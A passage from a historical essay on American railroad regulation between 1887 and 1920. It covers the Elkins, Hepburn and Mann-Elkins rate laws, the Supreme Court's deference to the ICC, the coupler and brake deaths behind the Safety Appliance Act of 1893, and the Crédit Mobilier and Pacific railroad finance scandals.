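| Competition could excuse a higher charge for a shorter trip | Mann-Elkins Act | 1910 |
| Rate increases took effect before anyone reviewed them | Mann-Elkins Act | 1910 |

#### The Elkins Act

Under the 1887 act, a prosecutor had to show both that a shipper had paid less than the published rate and that another shipper had paid more for a similar service. He could charge only the railroad's officers and agents. In February 1903 Congress passed a law, sponsored by Senator Stephen Elkins of West Virginia, that made any departure from the published rate an offence in itself. The law also extended liability to the company and to shippers who knowingly took rebates. Fines ran from $1,000 to $20,000, and Congress dropped the prison sentences it had added in 1889.

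The House passed the bill by 250 votes to 6, and it met no real opposition in the Senate. Many railroads welcomed the law because rebates cost them money, and historians still argue over whether the railroads wrote it.

The Elkins Act did not limit how high rates could be. A railroad could overcharge everyone in Troy and still comply, as long as it published the price. Favouritism also continued. Ripley catalogued subtler forms, such as "midnight tariffs", which a railroad published for one customer's benefit and soon withdrew. When cars were short, a railroad could also favour one coal mine by sending it more of them.

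#### The Hepburn Act

In February 1905 the House voted 326 to 17 to give the ICC power over rates, but the Senate let the bill die. The next year Representative William Hepburn of Iowa introduced a new bill, drafted by the ICC and backed by President Theodore Roosevelt. The House passed it without amendment, 346 to 7.

Two changes in the Hepburn Act of 1906 mattered most. The commission could now set a maximum future rate when a shipper complained and it found the existing rate unreasonable. Its orders also took effect automatically, after thirty days or more, unless a court suspended them or set them aside. A railroad that disobeyed faced a $5,000 fine for each offence. Delay no longer helped the railroad, which had to persuade a judge to intervene before the order took effect.

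Merrill thinks historians have underrated this second change. Gabriel Kolko treated the Senate's long debate over the bill as mostly theatre. Skowronek looked for the debate's meaning in a clause about punishing railroads that defied an order, though senators rarely mentioned that clause. Merrill's reading better explains what senators argued about for nearly four months. Almost everyone accepted that orders should take effect by themselves, so the open question was what a judge could do when a railroad asked for an injunction.

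Supporters of narrow review wanted judges to block a rate only if it was so low that it amounted to confiscating the railroad's property. The Supreme Court had ruled in an 1890 case from Minnesota that the Constitution required at least that much review. Supporters of broad review wanted judges to block any rate they thought unreasonably low, which would have let railroads argue the whole case again. Senator Isidor Rayner of Maryland said that courts would then try cases "as if no such body as the Interstate Commerce Commission had ever existed".

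Republican conservatives who favoured broad review also made the politics awkward for Roosevelt by arranging for Ben Tillman, a South Carolina Democrat with whom he was not on speaking terms, to manage the bill on the Senate floor. Roosevelt sent encouraging messages to one side and then to the other. The Senate defeated the amendments that would have settled the standard of review, and on 18 May 1906 it passed the bill without one, by 71 votes to 3. Two of the three opponents were the senators from Alabama, Troy's state. Jonathan Dolliver of Iowa, who supported the bill, admitted that "nobody knows exactly what the courts of the United States will do" with an order.

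Roosevelt signed the Hepburn Act on 29 June 1906. It extended the authority of the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) to express companies, sleeping cars and oil pipelines, banned most free passes, and let the ICC prescribe how railroads kept their accounts. The ICC's staff grew from 178 in 1905 to 527 in 1909.

#### The Supreme Court backs off

The courts answered Dolliver fairly quickly. In 1907 the Supreme Court ruled that a Texas shipper, the Abilene Cotton Oil Company, could not sue in court over an unreasonable interstate rate. It had to go to the ICC first, because the courts and the ICC would otherwise reach conflicting decisions on rates. Shippers lost their old right to sue over unreasonable charges, though it had never been of much practical use. If courts could not judge rates first, it was hard to see why they should replace the ICC's judgment with their own afterwards.

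In the same year, an Illinois Central case that had begun under the 1887 act reached the Court. The railroad asked the justices to adopt a list of rules for when a rate was reasonable. They refused, saying that such questions belonged to the commission and that whether the commission had given some testimony too much weight was a question of fact.

The leading decision came on 10 January 1910, in *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Illinois Central Railroad Company*, a case about how a railroad should distribute its cars during a shortage. The Court said that judges could ask whether an order was constitutional, whether it fell within the powers Congress had granted, and whether the commission had used those powers so unreasonably that it had in effect exceeded them. They could not set aside an order because they thought it unwise. Ballotpedia's *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Illinois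 Central Railroad Company* gives the vote as 6 to 1. Brewer, who had written the Maximum Rate opinion, dissented. Two years later the Court added that it would examine the facts only to see whether "substantial evidence" supported the order, a phrase that American courts still use.

Merrill calls this a strategic retreat. Congress had made its displeasure plain without giving instructions, and the justices backed down before Congress did something more drastic. The evidence is mostly timing, which fits well, since the tone of the decisions changed within a year of the Hepburn Act. But the Court had begun to defer to the ICC on facts in 1900 and 1901, and it still overruled the ICC in two cases in 1908. The act probably sped up a change that had already started.

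#### The Mann-Elkins Act

The 1906 law let railroads raise rates and wait for someone to complain. *Federal Regulation of the Railroads in U.S. President Theodore Roosevelt's Second Term*, from dwkcommentaries, describes a dispute over proposed increases that ran through 1907 and 1908, after a financial panic. In the spring of 1910 the western railroads announced another general increase. President William Howard Taft's administration got an injunction against it on 31 May. Three days later the Senate passed the Mann-Elkins bill, 50 to 12. The House had already passed its own version by a much narrower margin.

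Taft signed the act on 18 June 1910. The ICC could now suspend a rate increase before it took effect, and the railroad had to prove that the new rate was reasonable. The commission could investigate rates and set new ones without waiting for a complaint. Congress also removed the phrase about "substantially similar circumstances and conditions" from the short-haul rule, so a railroad that wanted to charge Troy more than Montgomery needed the commission's permission first.

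The act also gave the railroads something they had wanted before 1906 and Roosevelt had opposed, a specialist Commerce Court to review ICC orders. Congress abolished the court in 1913.

### Why reform took until then

The delay is as hard to explain as the reform. Congress had suitable wording available after the Maximum Rate decision, because Brewer's opinion quoted it from eleven states. A good explanation should account for why Congress left the defect alone from 1897 until 1906 and then fixed it by enormous majorities.

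Rising freight rates fit the timing of the push for reform well. Average freight revenue per ton-mile, the income from moving one ton one mile, fell for most of the 1890s. ICC statistics show it rising from about 0.72 cents in 1899 to 0.78 cents in 1904. While the market was pushing rates down, shippers lost relatively little from the commission's lack of power. Ripley dates the new unrest to 1899 and lists the rise in freight rates among its causes. But the increase was only about 8 percent, and most other prices were rising too, so rates hardly rose in real terms. Shippers may have reacted more to the change of direction, or to a few increases that hurt them badly, than to the average.

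**Mergers.** Alongside rate increases, Ripley lists consolidation and the concentration of financial power, also from 1899, as causes of the reforms. The two causes are hard to separate, because a shipper whose two railroads had come under one owner had lost the protection of competition and would be more suspicious of any increase. The Supreme Court may have unintentionally encouraged mergers in 1897, when it took away the ICC's power over rates and ruled in the Trans-Missouri case that agreements among competing railroads to set rates broke the antitrust law. Merger was one of the few ways left to control competition.

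Buck, in *Railroad Regulation Reinterpreted* (2025), argues that the main purpose of the era's railroad law was to check concentrated private power, which supports this explanation as an account of motive. But the Senate report Buck quotes dates from 1886. Fear of railroad power was much older than the reforms, so it can't by itself explain their timing.

Shippers were organised and using the commission well before the law collapsed, but they were not united. The Troy Board of Trade filed its complaint in 1892, and the freight bureaus of Cincinnati and Chicago had won their order by 1894. But Montgomery's merchants gained from the rates that Troy's merchants complained about, and a grain dealer with a secret rebate had no interest in ending rebates. From about 1900 Edward Bacon, a Milwaukee grain merchant, brought many shippers' groups into a national campaign for rate control. That helps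 explain why the campaign grew stronger, though rates had started to rise, which probably made Bacon's job easier.

Magazine journalism may have helped the reforms pass. Ida Tarbell's history of Standard Oil, which had grown rich partly on rebates, began to appear in *McClure's Magazine* in November 1902, three months before Congress passed the Elkins Act, although the George Rice cases in Ohio had already publicised the company's rebates in the 1880s. Ray Stannard Baker's articles on the railroads started in the same magazine in November 1905. They cannot explain the House's 326 to 17 vote for rate control, which came earlier, but they may have made it harder for senators to block the second bill. The railroads were worried enough about public opinion to run their own publicity campaign.

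Judging by the votes, the Senate was the clearest obstacle to rate regulation. The House passed rate bills in 1905 and 1906, both with almost no opposition. Roosevelt had campaigned on railroad reform in 1904, and in his annual message of December 1905 he called rate control the "most pressing need" in legislation. He then accepted Tillman as a floor manager and kept both factions hoping until they passed a bill.

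Merrill shows that this involved much evasion. Roosevelt did not win the narrow judicial review that reformers wanted, but the Court later supplied most of it. He deserves credit for when the bill passed, but less for what it turned out to mean. His influence explains the 1910 reforms less well, since he had left office by then.

State-level reformers explain the 1910 reform better than the earlier ones. Robert La Follette had fought the railroads as governor of Wisconsin before he entered the Senate in 1906, where he wanted stronger regulation than Roosevelt would accept. Albert Cummins, the governor of Iowa, joined him there in 1908. In 1910 they and other Republican rebels pushed for a tougher bill than Taft had proposed. State law had influenced federal wording earlier, when Congress took the Hepburn Act's phrase "set aside", which describes what a court may do to an order, from state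 codes. But state regulators had been showing Congress how to control rates since the 1870s, and for most of that time Congress did not follow.

Rising rates and mergers best explain why pressure for reform built up again after 1899. They cannot explain why the Senate gave way in 1906 after refusing in 1905. Roosevelt's election victory and his bargaining most likely explain that change, and organised shippers and journalists probably made it harder for senators to refuse. Officials' need for time to understand railroads had little to do with any of this.

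### 1906 or 1910?

The case for 1906 is that the Hepburn Act made it risky to ignore the commission's orders. Railroads could previously ignore an order and wait to be sued, but under the act they risked a penalty of $5,000 for each offence. Isaiah Sharfman, who wrote a long study of the ICC in 1931, observed that the penalties were so severe that railroads went to court to stop orders rather than wait for the commission to enforce them. The act also gave the commission the power to set rates for the first time.

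Effective regulation can be dated to 1910 rather than 1906 because nobody knew in 1906 how much force a commission order would have in court. If judges had kept retrying the facts, the 1906 law would mainly have changed which side filed the lawsuit. The Supreme Court did not set out its limits on review until January 1910. Even then, the commission's power over rate increases was weak until June, because it could act only after customers had paid the higher rate.

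The 1907 decisions weaken the first part of that argument, because within a year of the 1906 act the Court was already declining to reweigh the commission's evidence. The second part is true, but it is more about how good the regulation was than whether it bound the railroads. A railroad that received an order in 1908 had to obey it or persuade a judge to stop it. For maximum rates, 1906 is the better date, which gives a lag of 37 years from 1869. Choosing 1910 would give 41.

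The Hepburn Act, however, left the short-haul rule, which covered discrimination between places, as the Court had interpreted it in 1897. Congress did not restore the rule until 1910. The merchants of Troy had complained in 1892, so they waited eighteen years for a rule that would have made their railroad ask permission to charge more for a shorter haul.

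## Worker deaths: couplers, brakes and the Safety Appliance Act of 1893

The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 regulated what railroads charged but did nothing for the people who ran the trains. On 9 September 1868, Edward Laughlin, a 21-year-old brakeman, was joining two freight cars to a mail car at Ackley, Iowa. The cars rolled in too fast and drove the end of a brake rod into his stomach (Williams-Searle 1999, *Courting Risk*), and he died eight months later.

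Laughlin was doing a routine job. Railroads joined their cars with a link-and-pin coupler, an iron loop that fitted into a socket on the end of each car. The brakeman stood between the cars as they came together, guided the loop into the empty socket and dropped a pin through it. To separate the cars, he went back between them and pulled the pin out. If the sockets stood at different heights, or the cars moved faster than he expected, he could lose a finger or a hand, or be killed.

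Brakes were worse. Each freight car had its own hand brake, which a man tightened by turning a wheel on the roof. The Eno Center for Transportation's *President Benjamin Harrison (1889-1893)* describes brakemen running along the tops of moving cars from wheel to wheel, in any weather, while dodging low obstructions.

### What the ICC counted

The ICC's first national accident statistics covered the year to June 1889. Railroads reported 1,972 employees killed and 20,028 injured, including about 300 killed and 6,800 injured in coupling. In 1893 coupling killed 433 employees and injured 11,277, according to Commissioner McChord. The workforce was growing, so the counts overstate how fast the job became more dangerous. But the railroads wrote the reports, and Williams-Searle thinks the companies left out a great many injuries.

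Death and injury rates were highest for trainmen (the engineers, firemen, conductors and brakemen who worked on the trains). In 1889 one trainman in 117 died on the job and one in 12 suffered a reported injury. At those rates, a man who worked ten years would have had about a 1 in 12 chance of dying on the job and a better than even chance of at least one reported injury.

Falls from cars and blows from overhead obstructions killed 3.25 trainmen per thousand in 1889, and coupling killed 1.73, according to Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*. Together these accidents caused more than half of all trainmen's deaths. Coupling killed fewer men than braking but maimed far more. In 1893 there were 77 coupling injuries for every thousand trainmen, although a few of the injured had other jobs.

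### Remedies that did not reach freight trains

George Westinghouse patented an air brake in 1869. It sent compressed air from the locomotive directly to the brakes, so a broken hose could leave a train without brakes. By 1873, according to HowStuffWorks' *Railroad Expansion*, he had given each car its own tank of air, filled through a pipe from the locomotive. If the train came apart, the air in the tanks applied the brakes automatically.

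In April 1873 Eli Janney, a dry goods clerk from Virginia, patented a coupler that locked when two cars met, so nobody had to stand between them. The Pennsylvania Railroad adopted it for passenger cars in 1876 but kept links and pins on its 13,697 freight cars, according to Invention & Technology's *The Strongest Handshake in the World*.

These dates make the railroads look a little worse on brakes than they were. In 1886 and 1887 the Master Car Builders' Association, a society of the managers who designed and bought railroad cars, tested brakes on fifty-car freight trains at Burlington, Iowa. Lorenzo Coffin, who served on Iowa's railroad commission, was on board. In *Safety Appliances on the Railroads*, which he wrote from memory in 1902, he recalls that none of the brakes was safe at that length. They worked on trains of up to about thirty cars, but on fifty the shocks in an emergency stop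 could wreck the rear cars.

Westinghouse went back to Pittsburgh, set up fifty brakes in a workshop and experimented for about three months. In September 1887 his new brake stopped a fifty-car train going downhill at forty miles an hour within 500 feet. Railroads had a usable brake for short freight trains from the 1870s, but none for long ones until late 1887. No comparable technical problem delayed the coupler.

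### Why the railroads waited

An automatic coupler is useful only if the next car has one that fits. Passenger cars rarely left their own railroad, but companies constantly exchanged freight cars to avoid unloading them. If a quarter of all freight cars had automatic couplers and crews joined cars at random, only one pair in sixteen would have them on both cars. Real trains were not random, because a railroad's own cars were joined to each other more often than chance would predict. But northern railroads that had refitted their cars complained to Coffin that they still had to haul everyone else's.

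The industry was slow to agree on a coupler design. Inventors had patented more than 4,000 couplers by 1887, when the Master Car Builders adopted Janney's type as a non-binding standard. Janney's manufacturers gave up part of a patent in 1888 so that rivals could make compatible couplers, yet fewer than a tenth of the country's nearly one million freight cars had safety couplers that year. Railroads reported 47 styles in use in the year to June 1891. Many couplers sold as "Janney" would not join each other.

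Opponents of a federal law told Congress that the new equipment would cost $25 million to $30 million. Aldrich estimates that a worker's death cost a railroad perhaps $200 in this period. At that rate, the 433 coupling deaths of 1893 cost all American railroads together about $87,000, while a year's interest on $25 million at 5 percent would have been $1.25 million.

That comparison leaves out injuries and the cost of running the old coupler. ORHF's *Link and Pin* cites an estimate of about $60,000 a year in replacement parts for an average large railroad. McChord thought the new equipment had repaid the railroads well by 1913, through faster yard work and longer trains. Refitting was probably a good investment once most companies had done it, but the deaths gave no single company much reason to go first.

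Railroads paid little for a worker's death because courts gave them strong defenses against claims. A railroad could defeat a claim by showing that the worker had accepted the danger when he took the job, that a fellow employee had caused the accident, or that he had been partly careless himself. Railroads often used company rules as evidence of carelessness. The rules forbade brakemen to couple moving cars, but yardmasters allowed or even ordered it.

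A jury awarded Laughlin's estate $10,000, but the Iowa Supreme Court reversed the verdict because it thought the jurors had been too willing to overlook his supposed negligence. Iowa was one of the better states for a railroad worker to sue in, since its legislature had relaxed the rule against suing over a fellow employee's negligence in 1862. Surveys from about 1900, which covered other industries as well, found that only about half of fatally injured workers or their families recovered anything, and the average payment was about half a year's wages.

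For a long time the trainmen did not demand safer equipment either. Many saw staying calm around danger as proof of skill, and Laughlin's crewmates testified that he had misjudged the speed of the cars. Some also feared that automatic couplers would make them easier to replace during a strike, which had happened on the New York Central. Insurers often refused to cover trainmen, so their unions, the railroad brotherhoods, put much of their early effort into insuring members against death and disability.

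### Coffin's arithmetic and Harrison's messages

Coffin joined the Iowa commission in 1883. State law required it to investigate serious accidents, but by custom it investigated passengers' deaths and not trainmen's. An earlier annual report had treated trainmen's deaths as an unavoidable part of the job. Coffin began investigating these deaths and then campaigning. He spoke to car builders, churches and union conventions, and in one day he mailed more than two thousand letters to newspapers.

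There were no national figures, so Coffin made his own by scaling up Iowa's, first by miles of track. A railroad official told him to use the number of locomotives instead, because eastern lines ran many more trains per mile, and this gave a far larger total. When he presented his estimates to a conference of state commissioners in Washington, which he placed in 1888, they protested that he must be wrong. Kentucky's commissioners then asked their railroads for figures and found that Coffin's basis was too low.

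President Benjamin Harrison took up the cause in his December 1889 message to Congress, reprinted in *State of the Union Addresses of Benjamin Harrison*. He reported that nearly 10,000 brakemen had petitioned the ICC for automatic brakes and couplers, and that over 2,000 railroad employees had died in the year to June 1888. He called it "a reproach to our civilization" that workers should face as much danger as soldiers in wartime. Coffin believed Harrison's remarks rested on Coffin's own estimates. This is plausible, since the ICC had no national count for that year, and the first official count, a year later, was close to Harrison's number.

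Harrison asked again in each of the next three years. In his *Fourth Annual Message* of December 1892, he cited 2,660 deaths for the year to June 1891, nearly 16 percent of them from coupling. By then both parties had endorsed a safety law in their platforms.

Historians differ on whether the railroads supported the federal law. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2022) explains that state safety rules had become such a nuisance that the American Railway Association came to support a single federal standard. McChord agrees that the state coupler laws had made things worse, because they led to different couplers in different states. But Coffin remembered railroad presidents and general managers opposing the bill in committee, with the southern companies the most hostile. The Vanderbilt railroads encouraged him only in private. The president of the Pennsylvania told senators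 that his company would have the equipment before the bill's deadlines and asked them not to legislate. Many companies probably wanted a uniform standard but not a deadline with fines attached.

The bill barely passed. The House approved one version in July 1892, but the Senate passed a heavily rewritten one in February 1893, with ten votes against, so the House had to vote again in the last days of that Congress. Opponents kept the House sitting through the night of 21 February with motions to adjourn. On 27 February supporters needed a two-thirds majority and, by Coffin's recollection, got it with five votes to spare. Harrison signed the Safety Appliance Act on 2 March, two days before he left office.

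### A five-year deadline that became seven

The act required railroads, from 1 January 1898, to use only cars in interstate traffic that coupled automatically on impact and that a man could uncouple without going between them. Trains needed enough cars with power brakes for the engineer to control the speed without men on the roofs. Railroads had to fit handholds to the cars by the start of 1895. Each violation carried a fine of $100.

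Only 68 percent of cars had safety couplers by mid-1898. At an ICC hearing, Pennsylvania Railroad officials said they had equipped about half of their cars and asked for five more years, citing hard times. The economy had been in a depression since 1893, but the first company named on the petition, the Chicago & Alton, had paid an 8 percent dividend every year since 1888. The act allowed the ICC to grant more time, and it extended the deadline to January 1900 and then to 1 August 1900.

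The brake rule was also too vague to enforce, since Congress had required only a "sufficient" number of cars with power brakes. An amendment in 1903 set the minimum at half the cars in a train, and the ICC raised it to 85 percent in 1910. The commission had no inspector until 1899. In 1904 its inspectors found defects in 312 of every 1,000 cars they examined, so four years after the deadline many cars had the required equipment, but it was not in working order. By 1911 the rate had fallen to 45 per 1,000.

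### How far the law caused the fall

Aldrich's table of death rates allows a comparison with Britain, which did not require automatic couplers.

| Deaths per 1,000 trainmen | 1889 | 1895 | 1901 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, coupling | 1.73 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| US, braking | 3.25 | 2.44 | 2.03 |
| US, all causes | 8.52 | 6.45 | 7.35 |
| Britain, coupling | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Britain, all causes | 4.26 | 3.22 | 2.21 |

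The American death rate from coupling fell by 55 percent in twelve years, and the rate from braking by 38 percent. These figures compare single years, so some of the change is chance. More than half of the fall in coupling deaths had happened by 1895, when most cars still had links and pins and the original deadline was three years away, so the law can't fully explain that part. The depression probably helped, because accidents tend to fall when traffic is light and railroads hire fewer new men.

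The pace at which railroads bought couplers is better evidence of the law's effect. The share of equipment with automatic couplers rose from under a tenth in 1888 to about 23 percent in 1893, roughly three percentage points a year. Over the next five years it rose by about nine points a year, even though a depression left companies with less to spend. Some of the earlier buying was also a response to the prospect of a law. Coffin overheard the official in charge of the Burlington brake trials explain that the public would soon force railroads to install safety equipment, and that the railroads wanted to know what to buy.

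Adoption of automatic couplers would probably have sped up without the law, because couplers become more useful as more cars have them. But the slowest companies could have kept the work dangerous for everyone by sending out old cars. The law's common deadline dealt with that problem after voluntary standards had failed to.

McChord gave a more favorable figure, a drop of more than 85 percent between 1893 and 1911 in deaths and injuries combined, per car and locomotive. Coupling deaths alone fell from 433 to 209 while the number of trainmen rose by half, a fall of about two-thirds per man. Coupling injuries fell faster, from one for every 13 men in 1893 to one for every 62 in 1908, according to an ICC comparison in a newspaper held by Utah Digital Newspapers.

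Trainmen's deaths from all causes fell much less, by only 14 percent between 1889 and 1901, because deaths from causes other than coupling and braking rose from about 3.5 to 4.5 per thousand. The new equipment may have contributed to that rise. McChord credited the equipment with making longer and heavier trains possible, and the average freight load per train doubled between 1893 and 1911. American trainmen died at twice the British rate in 1889 and more than three times the British rate in 1901.

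### Making a death expensive

The Safety Appliance Act of 1893 required railroads to install safety equipment. It also made a small start on employer liability law, which changed what railroads paid when a worker died, by providing that workers hurt by an illegal car had not accepted the risk. Congress passed a broader liability law for railroads in 1906, but the Supreme Court struck it down in January 1908 because it also covered workers outside interstate commerce.

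Congress tried again with the Employers' Liability Act of 22 April 1908, which covered railroad workers in interstate commerce. A fellow employee's mistake no longer protected the company, and a worker's own carelessness now reduced his damages instead of defeating his claim. Aldrich estimates that a death that had cost a railroad perhaps $200 now cost it $2,000. Workers could also sue under this act and the Safety Appliance Act together. In a Supreme Court case published by Justia, a switchman hurt in October 1910 had done so and won in the Tennessee courts.

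Aldrich thinks liability laws did far more for safety than the many specific equipment rules Congress added after 1900, most of which dealt with minor risks. The death rate among railroad employees fell steadily after 1910, which fits this view. But the liability act was not the only cause, because employers in several industries were setting up safety departments in those years and workers were changing jobs less often.

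### Was a delay like this normal?

Britain had government railway inspectors from 1840. They examined new lines and investigated accidents, but they could only recommend better brakes and signals. In 1875 a royal commission arranged a contest between eight brakes at Newark, in England. Engineers made about seventy runs over six days, and Westinghouse's automatic brake won clearly, according to an account held by the Catskill Archive. Parliament did not require companies to use an automatic brake until 1889.

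On 12 June 1889 a crowded excursion train stalled on a hill near Armagh, in Ireland, then part of the United Kingdom. Its brakes worked only while the carriages stayed connected to the locomotive. The crew split the train to get the front half up the hill, and the rear carriages ran back down into another train. About 80 people died, many of them children. Eleven weeks later, on 30 August, Parliament passed a law that let the Board of Trade, which oversaw the inspectors, order automatic brakes on passenger trains and safer signalling.

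By this measure Britain was slower than the United States, since compulsion came in 1889, 49 years after its first inspectors. Yet British trainmen were much safer throughout. Aldrich attributes this to geography and money: American railroads carried mostly freight over long distances with thin traffic, so they built cheaply and used few signals. The 1889 law did little for British freight crews, who got their own safety act in 1900.

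New York's railroad commissioners pointed out in 1886 that Congress already regulated the hulls, boilers and engineers of steamships, and Harrison made a similar point in 1891. Congress had not acted on steamboats until 1838, 31 years after Robert Fulton's *Clermont* made its voyage up the Hudson and 22 years after a boiler explosion on the *Washington* killed several people. The boilers of the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati that same year, leaving about 150 people dead or missing.

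The 1838 law was weak. District judges appointed inspectors to decide whether boilers were safe, but the law didn't define "safe". The *Henry Clay* burned on the Hudson in July 1852, killing at least 70, and 33 days later Congress passed a much stricter law that required pressure tests for boilers and licences for pilots and engineers. Even that law depended on local enforcement. In April 1865 the *Sultana*, with a badly repaired boiler and more than 2,400 people on board, exploded near Memphis and killed an estimated 1,700. Congress created a central inspection service in 1871.

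The first federal steamboat statute came 22 years after the *Washington* explosion, and the first fairly effective one came 36 years after it. So railroads were not the only industry in which a known danger went three decades or more without a working law. But both the British law of 1889 and the steamboat law of 1852 came within weeks of an accident that killed dozens of passengers at once. In 1893 coupling accidents killed as many American railroad workers every ten weeks as died in the Armagh accident. They died one at a time, in different places, and no single accident forced Congress to act.

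### The four dates for worker safety

| Date | Year | Event |
|---|---|---|
| First well-documented harm | 1868 | Laughlin's accident, which a court record describes in detail |
| First state law | 1880s | Connecticut, Massachusetts and a few other states pass coupler laws |
| First federal statute | 1893 | Safety Appliance Act |
| First binding federal rule | 1900 | Final deadline for automatic couplers |

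Counting from 1868, state laws took 12 to 21 years, the federal statute took 25, and a binding rule took 32, arriving in 1900. None of the state laws of the 1880s was effective, according to Invention & Technology. For brakes, 1903 is arguably a better end date than 1900, because the federal statute's original wording on them was unenforceable.

The starting date is the weakest of the four because it relies on one well-recorded accident rather than a count of accidents, and Aldrich notes that only fragmentary information survives from before the 1880s. If we start instead in 1883, when Coffin joined a commission that was already reporting trainmen's deaths every year, the lags to the statute and to the binding rule shrink to 10 and 17 years.

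The binding rule came 7 years after the statute, compared with 19 years for freight rates. The safety law was easier to enforce because it was clear whether a car had an automatic coupler, whereas almost any freight rate could be called reasonable. McChord found that judges also generally read the safety law broadly, in years when the Supreme Court was reading the ICC's powers over rates narrowly.

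## Railroad finance: from Crédit Mobilier to federal control of securities in 1920

A shipper in Troy could compare two freight bills, and a brakeman knew when he had lost a finger to a coupler, but people who lost money through railroad finance often could not tell, because only the company had the figures. The best-documented case began in the 1860s, when insiders at the Union Pacific hired themselves to build the company's line, the eastern part of the first railroad to the Pacific.

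### How the insiders paid themselves

Congress chartered the Union Pacific in 1862. It gave the company land and lent it government bonds, which the company could sell for cash as it finished each section of track. From 1864 it also let the company issue its own first-mortgage bonds. If the company failed, the private investors who bought these had a claim on the railroad ahead of the government's. Each kind of bond totaled about $27.2 million.

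The company's managers could not simply keep this money, and the law required buyers of the railroad's stock to pay in cash. They used a construction company to get around both rules. In 1864 a group that included the Union Pacific's vice-president, Thomas Durant, took over a Pennsylvania corporation called the Crédit Mobilier of America. The group agreed to a price per mile as managers of the railroad and collected it as owners of the construction company, largely in the railroad's own bonds and stock. They divided what was left after construction costs among themselves, while the railroad still owed the debt.

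The early contract, at $50,000 a mile, made little profit. On 16 August 1867, Oakes Ames, a shovel manufacturer and congressman from Massachusetts, signed a lucrative one to build 667 miles at $42,000 to $96,000 a mile, about $47 million in all. Ames passed the contract to seven trustees, who divided the profits among Crédit Mobilier's shareholders. Government lawyers later alleged that the 667 miles included 138 that the railroad had already built for about $27,500 a mile.

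Nobody knows exactly what the scheme earned, partly because the railroad paid in securities worth less than their face value. EBSCO's biography of Ames puts the charge at $72 million for $53 million of work, a difference of $19 million, while other accounts put the difference at $44 million.

### Shares for members of Congress

In December 1867 Ames began offering Crédit Mobilier shares to members of Congress at their face value of $100, plus interest from July. Insiders thought the shares were worth at least double, and by February three or four times as much. The company had set aside 343 shares for Ames to place.

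William Kelley of Pennsylvania agreed to take ten shares but paid nothing for them. In January 1868 the shares earned a dividend of $800 in Union Pacific bonds, which Ames sold for $776, and in June they earned $600 in cash. Ames deducted the $1,047 that Kelley owed for the shares, including interest, and gave him a check for the remaining $329. A special committee under Luke Poland of Vermont reported these sums in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Credit Mobilier Investigation* (1873) and reached the same finding about James Garfield, the future president.

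Ames thought the Union Pacific already had all the legislation it needed, but he feared an investigation or a law that took something back. He wrote to another investor, Henry McComb, that he would put the shares "where it will do most good to us". Cadwallader Washburn of Wisconsin had introduced a bill on 9 December 1867 to regulate rates on the Pacific railroad, and the committee believed Ames had this bill in mind. In 1868 the House passed a resolution for a board to set the Pacific railroads' rates, but the Senate let it drop. The committee could not find that the shares had changed any member's official conduct, so it is only a suspicion that they contributed to the failure of rate control.

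### Two censures and a lawsuit

McComb quarreled with Ames, and the story reached the *New York Sun* during the 1872 presidential campaign. Three congressional investigations followed, according to American Heritage's *ultimate congressional scandal*. The Poland committee reported in February 1873 that most of the members involved had no corrupt motive and had merely been careless about what they were buying.

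The committee recommended that the House expel two members, Ames for selling the shares and James Brooks of New York for taking them. Brooks was one of the Union Pacific's government directors, whose job was to protect the public's interest in the line, and the law barred those directors from owning the railroad's stock. He had put 150 Crédit Mobilier shares in his son-in-law's name. The committee thought the evidence would have justified convicting both men under an 1853 bribery law, which carried up to three years in prison.

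On 27 February the House instead censured Ames, by 182 votes to 36, and Brooks, by 174 to 32, according to *Fast Facts*, a list of House disciplinary votes. Ames had not sought another term, and his current one had only days left. Both men died that spring. A Senate committee recommended expelling a senator from New Hampshire, but the Senate did not act.

Congress also tried to recover the money through an act of 3 March 1873, which directed the attorney general to sue the Union Pacific and anyone who had wrongly taken its property. He sued the railroad, Crédit Mobilier and about 150 people. Justice Ward Hunt dismissed the case the same year, ruling that the government could not sue to collect a debt owed to somebody else, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Circuit Court Opinions*.

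The U.S. Supreme Court agreed a few years later. At that stage of the case it had to assume that the government's allegations were true, and it said that if they were, worse frauds "were never perpetrated on a helpless corporation by its managing directors". But the money belonged to the Union Pacific, and the company's directors did not want it back. Perhaps nine-tenths of the shareholders, by value, had taken part in the contracts. A court-ordered repayment would have gone into a treasury controlled by many of the people who had just paid it. The government was only a lender, and its loan was not yet due.

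### Getting the loans back

The 1873 act also opened the Union Pacific's books to the Treasury, allowed dividends only from actual net earnings, and required Congress's consent for new stock or mortgages. Between 1879 and 1883 the company largely got around the mortgage restriction by issuing collateral trust bonds, which were backed by securities it held instead of by its track (Haney, *Congressional History of Railways*, 1910).

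The railroads' debt to the government was growing, because the government was paying the interest on the bonds it had lent them and the Supreme Court had ruled that they did not have to repay most of that interest until the bonds matured. By January 1873 the Union Pacific owed $33.4 million. In May 1878 Congress passed an act, written by Senator Allen Thurman of Ohio, that made the Union Pacific and the Central Pacific, which had built the western part of the line, set aside a quarter of their net earnings each year. Half of what the government owed them for carrying troops and mail went toward interest, and the other half went into a fund to repay the debt when it came due. If these amounts came to less than a quarter of net earnings, the companies had to pay the difference. A company that fell behind could not pay dividends.

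The weakness was the phrase "net earnings". Railroads wanted to subtract the cost of a new siding before calculating the government's quarter, although the siding would last for decades. The Union Pacific won that argument in the Court of Claims in 1885, and the government was still litigating similar expenses with the Central Pacific in 1891. The Central Pacific also leased other lines and moved traffic onto them, so that the track the government had paid for appeared to earn less. Haney found only one year in which the Union Pacific's payments matched the interest the government was paying, and no such year for the Central Pacific.

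The government eventually recovered most of its money. The Union Pacific went into receivership in 1893, and the investors who bought its main line in 1897 repaid the government loan on it in full, with interest. The Central Pacific agreed in 1899 to repay its debt over ten years. The lasting loss therefore fell less on the Treasury than on outside investors and on shippers, who used a railroad that carried far more debt than it had needed.

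### Leland Stanford's vouchers

In 1887 Congress created the Pacific Railway Commission, with three members and $100,000, to examine the railroads that had received government bonds. In San Francisco it questioned Leland Stanford, president of the Central Pacific and by then also a U.S. senator. The company had reimbursed him $733,725.68 for spending between 1870 and 1880, on vouchers mostly marked "general expenses" or "legal services". One voucher was for $171,781.89.

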